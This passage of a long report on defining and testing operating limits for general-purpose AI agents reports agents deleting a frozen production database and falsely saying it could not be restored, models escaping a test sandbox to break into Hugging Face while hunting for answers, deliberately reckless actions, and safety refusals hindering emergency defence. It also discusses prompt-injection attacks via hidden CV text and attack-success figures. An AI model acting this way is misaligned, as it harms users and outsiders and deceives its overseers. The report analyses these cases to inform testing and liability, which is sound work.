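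The bound also depends on the tests resembling real use. Bloomfield and Rushby want testers to select cases at random from an accurate profile of how people use the system, and to have a correct way of deciding which runs failed. They also warn about anything that builds up over time. An agent's memory is one example, since something stored in one run may cause a failure in a later one.

Random selection works badly for rare attacks. If one CV in 2,000 contains hidden instructions, which would fit the large study described earlier, a random sample of 3,000 CVs has a 22% chance of containing none. An agent that obeys every hidden instruction could then pass with a perfect score. If hidden instructions later spread to one applicant in 20, the same agent will fail on 5% of CVs, fifty times the bound. Testers should deliberately add hostile CVs, but the results won't give a failure rate for real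 use because attackers keep looking for wording that works.

### Probabilistic ODDs

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a program that tells cats from dogs to show how much the mix of tests matters. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester shows it 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Tests that cover every pair of values have the same weakness, because they give rare and common conditions similar weight.

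Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. An engineer divides the operating conditions into classes, estimates how often each occurs, and draws tests in those proportions. The engineer also records which conditions tend to occur together, such as lightning and storms, and keeps splitting classes until the failure rate is probably uniform within each one. If a company already has test results from a different mix of conditions, it can reweight them to match.

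Standard statistics then gives the number of tests. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the tester expects, the number of tests n must be at least

(z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts in each direction. Both are about 1.645 for a 5% risk. For a limit of 0.1% and an expected rate of half that, n comes to about 31,500. This is ten times the 3,000 runs above, mainly because the calculation allows for some failures and gives a good system a 95% chance of passing.

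An average can also hide a high failure rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. Its failure rate is far below that limit for light-skinned people and twice the limit for dark-skinned people, yet its average rate is about at the limit. He concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately. For the office agent, this means each group of applicants needs its own sample of tests.

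Wiesbrock's main worked example is automatic train operation, for which he models tracks, signals and weather. He developed the method for systems that recognise objects, though he expects the ideas to apply more widely. Applying them to a general-purpose agent would require knowing how often people give it each kind of task, and with which documents and permissions. Logs could provide some of this information, but the mix of tasks would change whenever staff found a new use for the agent, and the old probabilities would no longer be accurate.

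### Envelopes learned from data

Software might be able to infer the limits from records if nobody can write them by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are quantities such as speed and altitude. The program gives each point a function that is highest at the point and falls smoothly with distance, then combines these functions into a score between 0 and 1. A new situation is inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers use held-back records to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than, say, 10% of similar situations.

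Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes with two to twelve dimensions and on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, for which they already knew the correct ODD. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and checked each envelope with a million new points. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were correct. But it found only 59% of the points that belonged inside for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because large parts of the ODD did not appear in the records.

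For a safety device, this is the better kind of error, because the system would refuse many acceptable situations but accept few bad ones. But the high precision depends on the records. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the method finds where data are dense, whether or not those conditions are safe. If an office agent had been emailing staff files to the wrong people for a year, an envelope built from its logs would include that behavior.

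The method also requires conditions that engineers can express as numbers. Software can turn a CV into numbers, but adding a line of hidden instructions to the CV might barely change them. More dimensions can also make the method less accurate. In one test with five dimensions and sparse data, the learned region overlapped the true one by less than 3% under the default width setting and a fixed threshold, and by up to 59% under another setting. The method hasn't been applied to general-purpose agents, and it would probably be more useful for detecting unusual activity in an agent than for deciding what the agent may do.

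### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers often state a guarantee together with the conditions under which it holds. For instance, a bridge will carry 40 tonnes if the wind stays below a certain speed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for agents, using probabilities. It describes three layers of checks, in which each layer after the first assumes what the previous one guarantees.

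Their example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a plan that would disturb people during rest hours. The operational layer checks whether conditions are still within the ODD, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. It also sets which tools the robot may use and how long the robot may continue before a checkpoint. The functional layer controls movement, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm.

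If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%. This minimum holds even if the layers tend to fail together, as they might if they share a language model.

The three probabilities are hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative numbers and report no experiment. They point out that the steps of an agent's run aren't independent, so the usual statistical methods don't apply directly. If the developer updates the model, someone has to estimate all the probabilities again. The design covers only a single agent, and handling messages from other agents would need a further layer.

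In the ordinary form of such a contract, a broken assumption cancels the guarantee. If an office agent's guarantee assumed "no hostile text in the input", the hostile CV would void it. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees to weaken in proportion to how badly the assumption fails instead. That requires a way to measure how far an agent's behaviour is from acceptable behaviour, and they say no suitable measure exists yet for the meanings that language models handle. Their proposal is aimed at agents based on language models and is useful as a list of what a guarantee would have to specify, but it can't yet provide a guarantee for a product.

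### Rules enforced outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather put simpler systems around an AI component, so that people don't have to trust it as much. For agents, the simplest version is code that checks every tool call. Hong and colleagues tested such checks on their three single-domain agents. When the rules appeared only in their written instructions, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the user was trying to cause trouble. With the checks on, there were no such violations, by construction.

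The checks didn't make the agents less useful. The in-car assistant completed 72% of its tasks with them and 59% without, and the other agents did about as well or somewhat better. Hong and colleagues suggest that an error message explaining what went wrong helps an agent because it can then try something else. But the zero result applies only to rules that code can check, and these agents had narrow jobs.

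Fixed rules are a poor fit for a general-purpose agent. *Sapien* points out that sending money is right when the user asks the agent to refund a customer and theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow both or forbid both. The Google system described in the paper therefore has a language model write new rules for each request, and ordinary code enforces most of them.

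For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rules would require the agent to list recent transactions before paying anyone, and then to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's list. The model that writes the rules receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or web pages, so a hostile document normally cannot influence it. A document can influence the rules when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in it, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The system then waits until the agent has fetched the list and writes further rules from it.

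The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken complete control of the agent, and asked whether the rules would allow any series of tool calls that achieved the attacker's goal. They used two sets of tasks:

| | Short tasks (AgentDojo) | Long tasks (Toolathlon) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 97 tasks, 949 attacks | 108 tasks, 212 attacks |
| Attacks blocked by task-specific rules | 93–95% | 65% |
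| Attacks blocked by a list of allowed tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Effect on task success | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed | Within 4% of an agent without rules |

The figures for short tasks come from four models, and the figures for the full set of long tasks come from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. On a smaller set of long tasks, the share of attacks blocked ranged from 62.5% to 85% across the four models. The rules also take time to write, and the average long task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

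These are the most encouraging results for general-purpose agents among the 2026 methods, and they are more convincing because they assume the agent is fully hijacked. On the long tasks, though, about a third of the attacks could still succeed. Most of those depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote or read, which code can't judge. For example, one of the attackers' goals was to make an agent summarising interview feedback change a candidate's rejection to a "strong hire". The agent has to write the summary file to do its job, so file permissions can't block a false summary without also blocking an honest one.

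Hong and colleagues object to having a model write rules for each task, because this brings back the unreliability that the rules were supposed to remove. The isolation in *Sapien* protects well against hostile text but not against ordinary mistakes. Some attacks on the long tasks were possible because the rules named the right folder but not the file, so the attacker could change other files there. The system also takes the user's request at face value, so a vague request like "Handle my inbox" produces very broad rules and in effect sets the agent's operating limits.

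The code that enforces the rules needs testing as well. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined points in agents' control software where the next step depends on the model's output. Existing tests tried every outcome at only 15 of the 30 points that enforced policies, and at 14 of the 98 that controlled the agents' overall workflow. Programmers already know how to test this kind of code, such as a rule that rejects an email address.

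### What happens to generality

An envelope narrow enough to test may be too narrow for the buyers. The firm wanted a general assistant, but the sample envelope describes a program for screening CVs. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), a proposal for engineering reliable agents, openly accepts this trade-off by confining a general-purpose model to a defined professional domain, making it a specialised "Job Performer".

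A firm that screens CVs every week might be happy with an agent restricted to jobs whose operating limits have been written down and tested. But it would lose the agent's help with odd jobs, such as working out which guests at a lunch the caterer forgot to charge for, because nobody will write and test limits for a job that comes up once a year. Such jobs are a large part of the reason to buy a general-purpose agent.

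A firm can limit an agent's permissions even when it can't list the agent's tasks. It may not know what its staff will ask for next month, but it knows which tools it has connected, and it can decide that no task justifies emailing staff files to a stranger. Limiting permissions also avoids much of the problem of test coverage. A tester can check whether the email tool rejects outside addresses by sending addresses straight to the tool, without running the agent through a million combinations of office tasks.

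The reply works for some kinds of harm. A permanent limit on permissions has to allow everything that any legitimate task needs, and an office agent that can never pay an invoice or email a customer isn't much use. Rules written for each task can be tighter, and the results in *Sapien* suggest that they only slightly reduce the number of tasks completed. But that comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing Python. On the long tasks, the researchers removed the tool for running Python code from every agent, including the one without rules, because code can do almost anything and is very hard to check in advance. The tool that contributes most to the generality of an agent like Claude Code is therefore among the hardest to limit.

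Limits on permissions also don't prevent bad work within those limits. An agent that can only read CVs and write a shortlist can still produce an unfair shortlist. Such limits may be enough for the caterer's bill, but for a task like recruitment, where a wrong answer is itself the harm, the firm would still need the kind of assessment Khlaaf describes, with tests for that use.

A builder could combine the two by selling a general-purpose agent with few default permissions and allowing access to staff files or payments only for tasks with tested operating limits. The product would then need a reliable way to identify each task. A manager who types "sort out the applications folder" may want the files renamed, or may want the applicants ranked, which is a recruitment decision.

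## What limits do AI companies state and test now, and what have failures shown?

Large AI companies publish only parts of an operating envelope for their agents. Usage policies forbid certain uses, and product documentation warns about certain conditions. System cards, the documents that developers release with new models, report tests.

### Usage policies and product warnings

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar rules on using AI in recruitment. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, credit and insurance, without human review. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in similar areas. Anthropic's September 2025 policy calls for a qualified professional to review output in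 such areas and for the organisation to disclose its use of AI, but only where the output is consumer-facing. All three companies ban fraud and malware outright.

So the manager in the office case could use any of these companies' models to shortlist applicants, as long as a person reviewed the result. The review might catch an unfair ranking, but it wouldn't stop the leak, because the agent emails the staff files while it is still working through the CVs. The policies resemble a permissive operational design domain (ODD), since they allow whatever the company hasn't excluded. They mainly cover what people use a model for, while warnings about inputs and permissions tend to appear in product documentation.

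Google, describing its defences for Gemini, warns that emails, documents and calendar invites may contain instructions to leak a user's data. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes two measures from February 2026. An "Elevated Risk" label warns users before they take risky actions, such as connecting ChatGPT to an internal network, and Lockdown Mode limits or disables risky features such as web browsing. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for agent builders, has advice for products where a person approves steps as the agent works, but the builder or deployer still has to choose which steps need approval.

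These warnings are useful, but they leave a hard judgement to the customer. An employee who sees the label has to decide whether a particular connection is worth the risk, even though a CV with white text hidden on a white page looks like any other CV.

Google's documents can also make the limits hard to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* recommends the model for agentic work and advanced coding, but refers readers to the earlier model's card, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for known limitations, acceptable uses and safety policies.

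Anthropic enforces one of its limits in the product. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification programme. This is closer to geofencing a car than to printing a warning in its manual, but it covers only those two fields and not office work.

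### Prompt-injection tests

Developers usually report prompt injection results as the share of attacks that succeed. The table gives results for three models released or updated between June and October 2026.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
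| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The coding figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. The Decoder reported the browser and Gray Swan results (Gray Swan is a security firm). The last row is the failure rate implied by GPT-6 Sol's score of 97.13% on indirect injection, which OpenAI published in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) contrasted that score with the model's 99.99% on direct injection. The hostile CV in the office case is an indirect injection.

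Whether these low rates are low enough depends on how many attacks an agent meets. Suppose real attacks worked as often as those in the GPT-6 Sol test, about one time in 35. A firm that received one hostile CV a year would expect one successful attack in 35 years, while a recruitment platform that received 10,000 a year would expect 287 every year. The platform would also learn about the problem much sooner, which is one reason a builder with many customers is better placed to test for it than a firm of 40 people.

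Even if the 129 browser scenarios behind the 0% result were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, and other tests may find weaknesses that these missed. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark on which an attack has worked against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The vendor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to ordinary office work than a short test with a single web page.

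Attack success rates from different system cards are hard to compare because the attacks change. In February 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test. In June, it reported a 2.09% success rate for a newer model, Opus 4.8. The increase more likely reflects a harder test than a worse model.

### The same model under different conditions

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, show how much the success rate of attacks can depend on the agent's environment. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, with a setting that lets it reason for longer before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1%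 with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, so the number of scenarios may have been small.

A further test kept the environment fixed and changed only the safeguards. Anthropic attacked three of its models while they used a web browser, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, gives these rates:

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
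| Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

*Prompt Injection Robustness* notes that the 0.68% for Mythos Preview was one success in 148. Also out of 148, the attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 119 times without safeguards and 11 times with them.

A buyer therefore needs to know more than the name of the model. Two builders could both advertise an agent that runs on Opus 4.6, but the one without the safeguards would be about eleven times as easy to hijack in a browser. A firm that read only the coding result would have had no warning about the browser or the graphical interface. The results for Mythos Preview suggest that the agent's surroundings matter less as models improve, at least against the attacks in these tests. On the graphical interface, too, single attempts against it worked less than 0.5% of the time.

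### Destructive actions and missing conditions

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in realistic browsing and workplace settings and found it significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, OpenAI also reported a separate comparison in which Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time and Astra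 0%. But Socket points out that Astra did overstep in outside evaluators' simulations, where it created fake identities and tried to attack the people who maintain open-source software.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of which operating conditions a developer now tests. The table sorts the card's sections by the kinds of condition introduced earlier.

| Condition | Related tests |
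| --- | --- |
| Task | Realistic work environments; a simulation based on OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent |
| User | Users under 18; simulated users in mental-health conversations |
| Input | Prompt injection |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings |
| State of the data | A broken search tool |
| Other agents | Unintended communication between agents |
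| Length of run | No section of its own |

This covers more than a test of chatbot answers would. But none of the headings refers to agents shared by people with different access rights, or to out-of-date company records. Such cases may come up inside the work environments, though a buyer couldn't separate out their failure rates. The simulation based on internal traffic is a good way to get a realistic mix of tasks, but that mix comes from an AI company, and a firm of 40 people would have a different one.

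Anthropic's tests of agent safety have mostly concerned hostile people. For Mythos 5.1, the company tested malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations, and prompt injection. These tests don't cover an honest manager who types a vague request, although Anthropic's separate alignment tests examine some of what could go wrong in that case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that the card for Fable 5.2 also has sections on escapes from test environments and on publishing harmful code.

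### How many agents come with published tests

The system cards above are for models, and few companies publish tests of the finished agents built on them. The AI Agent Index records 45 facts about each of 30 leading agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Only four of the 30 had a system card of their own. According to heise online's *AI agents*, developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and disclosed a safety assessment for only four of the 13 most autonomous ones.

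The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, with the gaps concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other systems. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the study's lead author, Leon Staufer, says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying language model.

The index measures disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly in private looks the same as one that doesn't test at all. Customers can't tell them apart either, so the firm in the office case couldn't have chosen the better-tested of two agents unless a builder had shown it the results privately.

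### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an application. About nine days in, he wrote on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Before the deletion, Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. Afterward, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restore worked.

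Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post on X and wrote that it should never have been possible. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

The agent was doing the task Replit sold it for, and no attacker was involved. The dangerous condition was that the agent had permission to delete live data and only a written instruction not to. Replit could have foreseen this. Programmers have long kept test data apart from live data because people also delete things by mistake, and Replit knew that its product attracted non-programmers who might not know to ask for the separation. Lemkin could foresee that the agent might make mistakes, since he had already complained about several, but he had less reason to expect that nothing would enforce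 a freeze.

Replit could also have tested for this with little effort. An engineer could declare a freeze, give the agent a task that gave it a reason to change the database, and repeat this a few hundred times. A better test would be to send a delete command straight to the database tool during a freeze and check that the tool rejected it. The developer of the underlying model could have tested whether the model follows a freeze in general, but it didn't control how Replit connected the agent to customers' data. Lemkin could have run the test on a copy of his database if he had known he needed one.

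The false report about restoring the data also matters, because a user who supervises an agent often depends on its account of what it has done and whether it can undo those actions. Lemkin recovered his data because he didn't rely on the agent's report.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model carries out complex cyberattacks in an isolated environment. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The models searched for the answers instead of solving the challenge as intended. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but in its technical report on the incident OpenAI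 attributes the intrusion mainly to a more capable research model used only internally.

OpenAI maintains that the models had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) says they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. It also reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails made them refuse much of the work. The team then switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Limits that Anthropic had set to prevent attacks therefore also hindered a defender, and an emergency leaves little time to apply to a verification programme.

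OpenAI may have had no way to predict the route the models took out, because the weakness they used was previously unknown, but this general kind of event was much easier to predict. OpenAI's own report lists two earlier episodes. In May, agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. By the time of the intrusion, OpenAI therefore had evidence that its agents would interfere with the systems around them. It was also running models with weakened refusals, which made isolating the test more important.

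Like any large software host, Hugging Face could expect attacks in general, but it could not have known about this test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it. It was an affected outsider, and it had to do part of the clean-up. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still praised OpenAI's cooperation. He called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

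Only OpenAI could have tested for this condition beforehand, because nobody else had the research model. It could have given agents very hard problems with a tempting way to cheat, inside an environment with an extra barrier around it. The Astra system card, published about six weeks after the disclosure, includes a test of this type, which checks whether the model leaves a honeypot (a planted trap) alone while it struggles with difficult ExploitGym problems. The card also reports testing for unintended communication between agents. These tests show that the behaviour can be measured, though it's easier to design a test once an incident has shown what to look for.

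### The German ruling on AI summaries

In both incidents, somebody other than the company had to discover or repair some of the damage. A Munich court has considered how far an AI company can rely on other people to check its product's output. The case was about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. One overview had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). On 28 May 2026 the court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable.

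Google argued that users could follow the links to check the sources, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges treated the summary as content in its own right rather than a list of search results. They found that readers had no indication that it was unreliable. According to Semafor, the court also reasoned that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check every answer. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

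The point about purpose applies well to agents, because people buy them to avoid doing each step themselves. A builder that sells an agent "for any office task" can't easily argue that the customer should have repeated the work. Checking also comes too late for some actions. A reader can still doubt a false summary, but nobody can recall staff files once a stranger has them. The person harmed may also have had no chance to check. The publisher in Munich wasn't the one reading Google's disclaimer, and the employees in the office case never saw the agent's warnings.

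The comparison is weaker on control. In a summary quoted by PPC Land, Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, lists Google's sole control over the technology among the court's four main arguments. An office agent has a developer, a builder and a deployer, and the deployer may have connected the files that leaked. An agent can also offer a better check than a link by asking for approval before it sends an email. If an employee approves sending the staff files to a stranger, the builder has a stronger defence than Google had. That defence would be weaker if the agent asked so often that employees stopped reading the requests.

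The court also dealt with a different legal subject, a false public statement, and the main remedy was an order to stop repeating it. Deleting a database or emailing a file isn't a statement, and anyone harmed would usually want compensation. The closest parallel in the office case would be a shortlist in which the agent invents a fraud conviction for an applicant, though perhaps only the manager would read it. Even then, an interim decision by a regional court, which Google planned to appeal, wouldn't bind a court deciding a claim about an agent.

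## What uses and conditions does product law expect a manufacturer to foresee?

A manufacturer is responsible for the ways people will predictably use its product, including some that the instructions forbid. Safety regulations apply this principle before a sale to keep unsafe products off the market, and courts apply it after an accident when deciding whether the manufacturer has to pay. Neither the regulations nor liability law provides a complete list of conditions, so the manufacturer has to work out what people are likely to do, and a regulator or judge may later disagree.

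### Two EU safety regulations

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), on general product safety, governs consumer goods that no more specific law covers. It has applied since 13 December 2024. A product is safe under the regulation if it presents no more than a minimal, acceptable risk under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale, so it is the first to define those conditions. It must also keep its technical file for ten years. A product that meets official standards is presumed safe, but an authority with evidence of danger can still act.

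Several factors in the assessment would matter for an agent. The manufacturer has to consider other products that people will foreseeably use with its own, including separate items that change how its product works. Where the nature of the product requires it, the assessment also covers any ability to learn and protection against malicious outsiders.

This regulation would still probably not cover the office agent. It applies only to products that are meant for consumers or likely to reach them, though the European Union includes professional products that later move into the consumer market. The regulation protects health and safety, and a leak of staff files doesn't usually injure anyone.

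The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, defines misuse more clearly. It applies from January 2027 (Heuer-James and Schmeling, *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023). Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the instructions don't intend "but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". When the manufacturer determines the machine's limits, it must account for this misuse as well as the intended use, even if the manual doesn't mention the misuse.

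The same regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. It also requires that a machine that learns and works with some autonomy not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". Neither rule binds the builder in the office case, because office software isn't machinery. The second rule would be difficult to apply anyway, because the builder sold the agent without a defined task.

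### Why predictable carelessness counts

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 2,000 packaging machines, and each jams once a day. The manual tells workers to switch the machine off before they clear a jam. If they forget once in 10,000 jams, workers will put a hand into a running machine about 50 times in a year of 250 working days. The manufacturer can be almost certain that someone will do this, even though any one worker is unlikely to. A guard that stops the motor when opened can prevent these accidents. Telling workers to be more careful would prevent fewer, since the manual already tells them to switch the machine off.

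One reasonable objection is that careful buyers pay for guards they don't need. Some people may also take less care if they expect the machine to protect them. The law limits the added expense by requiring manufacturers to foresee only predictable behaviour, so a lawnmower manufacturer needn't design for someone who lifts one to trim a hedge. It can also reduce compensation for people who were careless. But the person hurt is often not the careless one, as with the employees in the office case.

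An agent's users will be careless in predictable ways too. They will approve requests without reading them, connect more accounts than a task needs, and type vague instructions. A builder with thousands of customers can see how often each happens.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that first reach the market or go into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

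The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front, name AI systems and treat their providers as manufacturers. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

In the office case, the builder is a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name. The developer made the model, which is a component, and is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The firm would become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the builder's control and then put it into service. Unless a more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial only if it changes the agent's performance, purpose or type in a way the builder's original risk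 assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A builder that advertises "any office task" would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the firm connecting staff files.

The new rules may also cover some agents released before the start date. The European Union treats an AI system as newly marketed when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it. An agent launched in October 2026 could therefore come under the new rules when its builder gives it a new model or a powerful new tool, although courts will have to decide which updates are substantial enough.

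#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The European Union judges expected safety by what the public at large may expect, regardless of what a particular buyer knew. Reasonably foreseeable use covers the use that the manufacturer's information describes, the ordinary use that follows from the design, and use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". It includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

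The design of a general-purpose agent makes a very wide range of uses ordinary. A saw's shape rules out most tasks, whereas an agent will attempt almost anything a user types. A builder could narrow the foreseeable uses by making the agent refuse some tasks or by not giving it the tools for them. Excluding those tasks only in the terms of service would achieve much less, because the agent would still accept them.

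Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products, the effect of continued learning, and relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under the recitals on learning, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. So an agent's builder can't defend itself just by showing that nobody predicted the particular steps the agent took.

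Other companies' tools are a harder case. A manufacturer is liable for a component that it supplies or agrees to, but making a connection possible doesn't count as agreement. If a firm using the agent connects an obscure calendar tool that is defective, the manufacturer may avoid liability for the tool. It can still be liable for a weakness in the agent itself, because it is foreseeable that people will connect tools to it.

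#### Proving the defect

Few employees could prove what went wrong inside a language model. The European Union therefore requires national courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as the directive requires;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

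Otherwise, a claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use as an example of an obvious malfunction. An employee may see an agent that emails staff files to a stranger as a similar case, but the builder would reply that the agent worked as designed until an applicant deceived it. The claimant may do better to argue that proving the claim is excessively difficult, and to ask the court for the builder's logs and test results. The possibility of such a request gives builders a reason to run tests they would be willing to show a judge.

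#### Defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. The relevant period continues after the sale for as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates, so the builder of a cloud-based agent has to keep up with new research.

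This defence won't help much with prompt injection. It depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on whether anyone could fix it, and security specialists have discussed prompt injection publicly for years. The lack of a complete fix is more relevant to the earlier question of whether the product is defective, where the builder could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect an agent that no hidden text can fool. That argument is plausible if the hidden text only adds a misleading sentence to a summary, but much less so if the agent has unrestricted access to staff files and email.

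Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect arose after the sale. The European Union denies them this defence if the defect was caused by software under their control or by a lack of updates needed for safety. A builder that replaces an agent's model with one that is easier to hijack is therefore liable for the change. The exception does not apply when a customer refuses to install a security update, because installation is then beyond the builder's control.

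The builder also can't pay an injured employee less by blaming the applicant who hid the text or the firm that connected the files, though it may be able to recover some of the money from them later under national law. A contract clause such as "use at your own risk" has no effect against an injured person's claim under the directive.

### Who can claim, and for what

All this helps only people who have suffered the right kind of damage. Companies can't claim at all. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Applied to the office case and some variations on it, the rules give these results:

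| Who | Loss | Claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm | The cost of investigating the leak | No, because it is a company |
| An employee | A stranger has her home address and salary | No, a privacy breach alone isn't enough |
| An employee | A thief uses leaked details to take money from his account | Probably not, because this is purely financial loss |
| An employee | A psychiatric illness that a doctor diagnoses after the leak | Yes, if the defect caused it |
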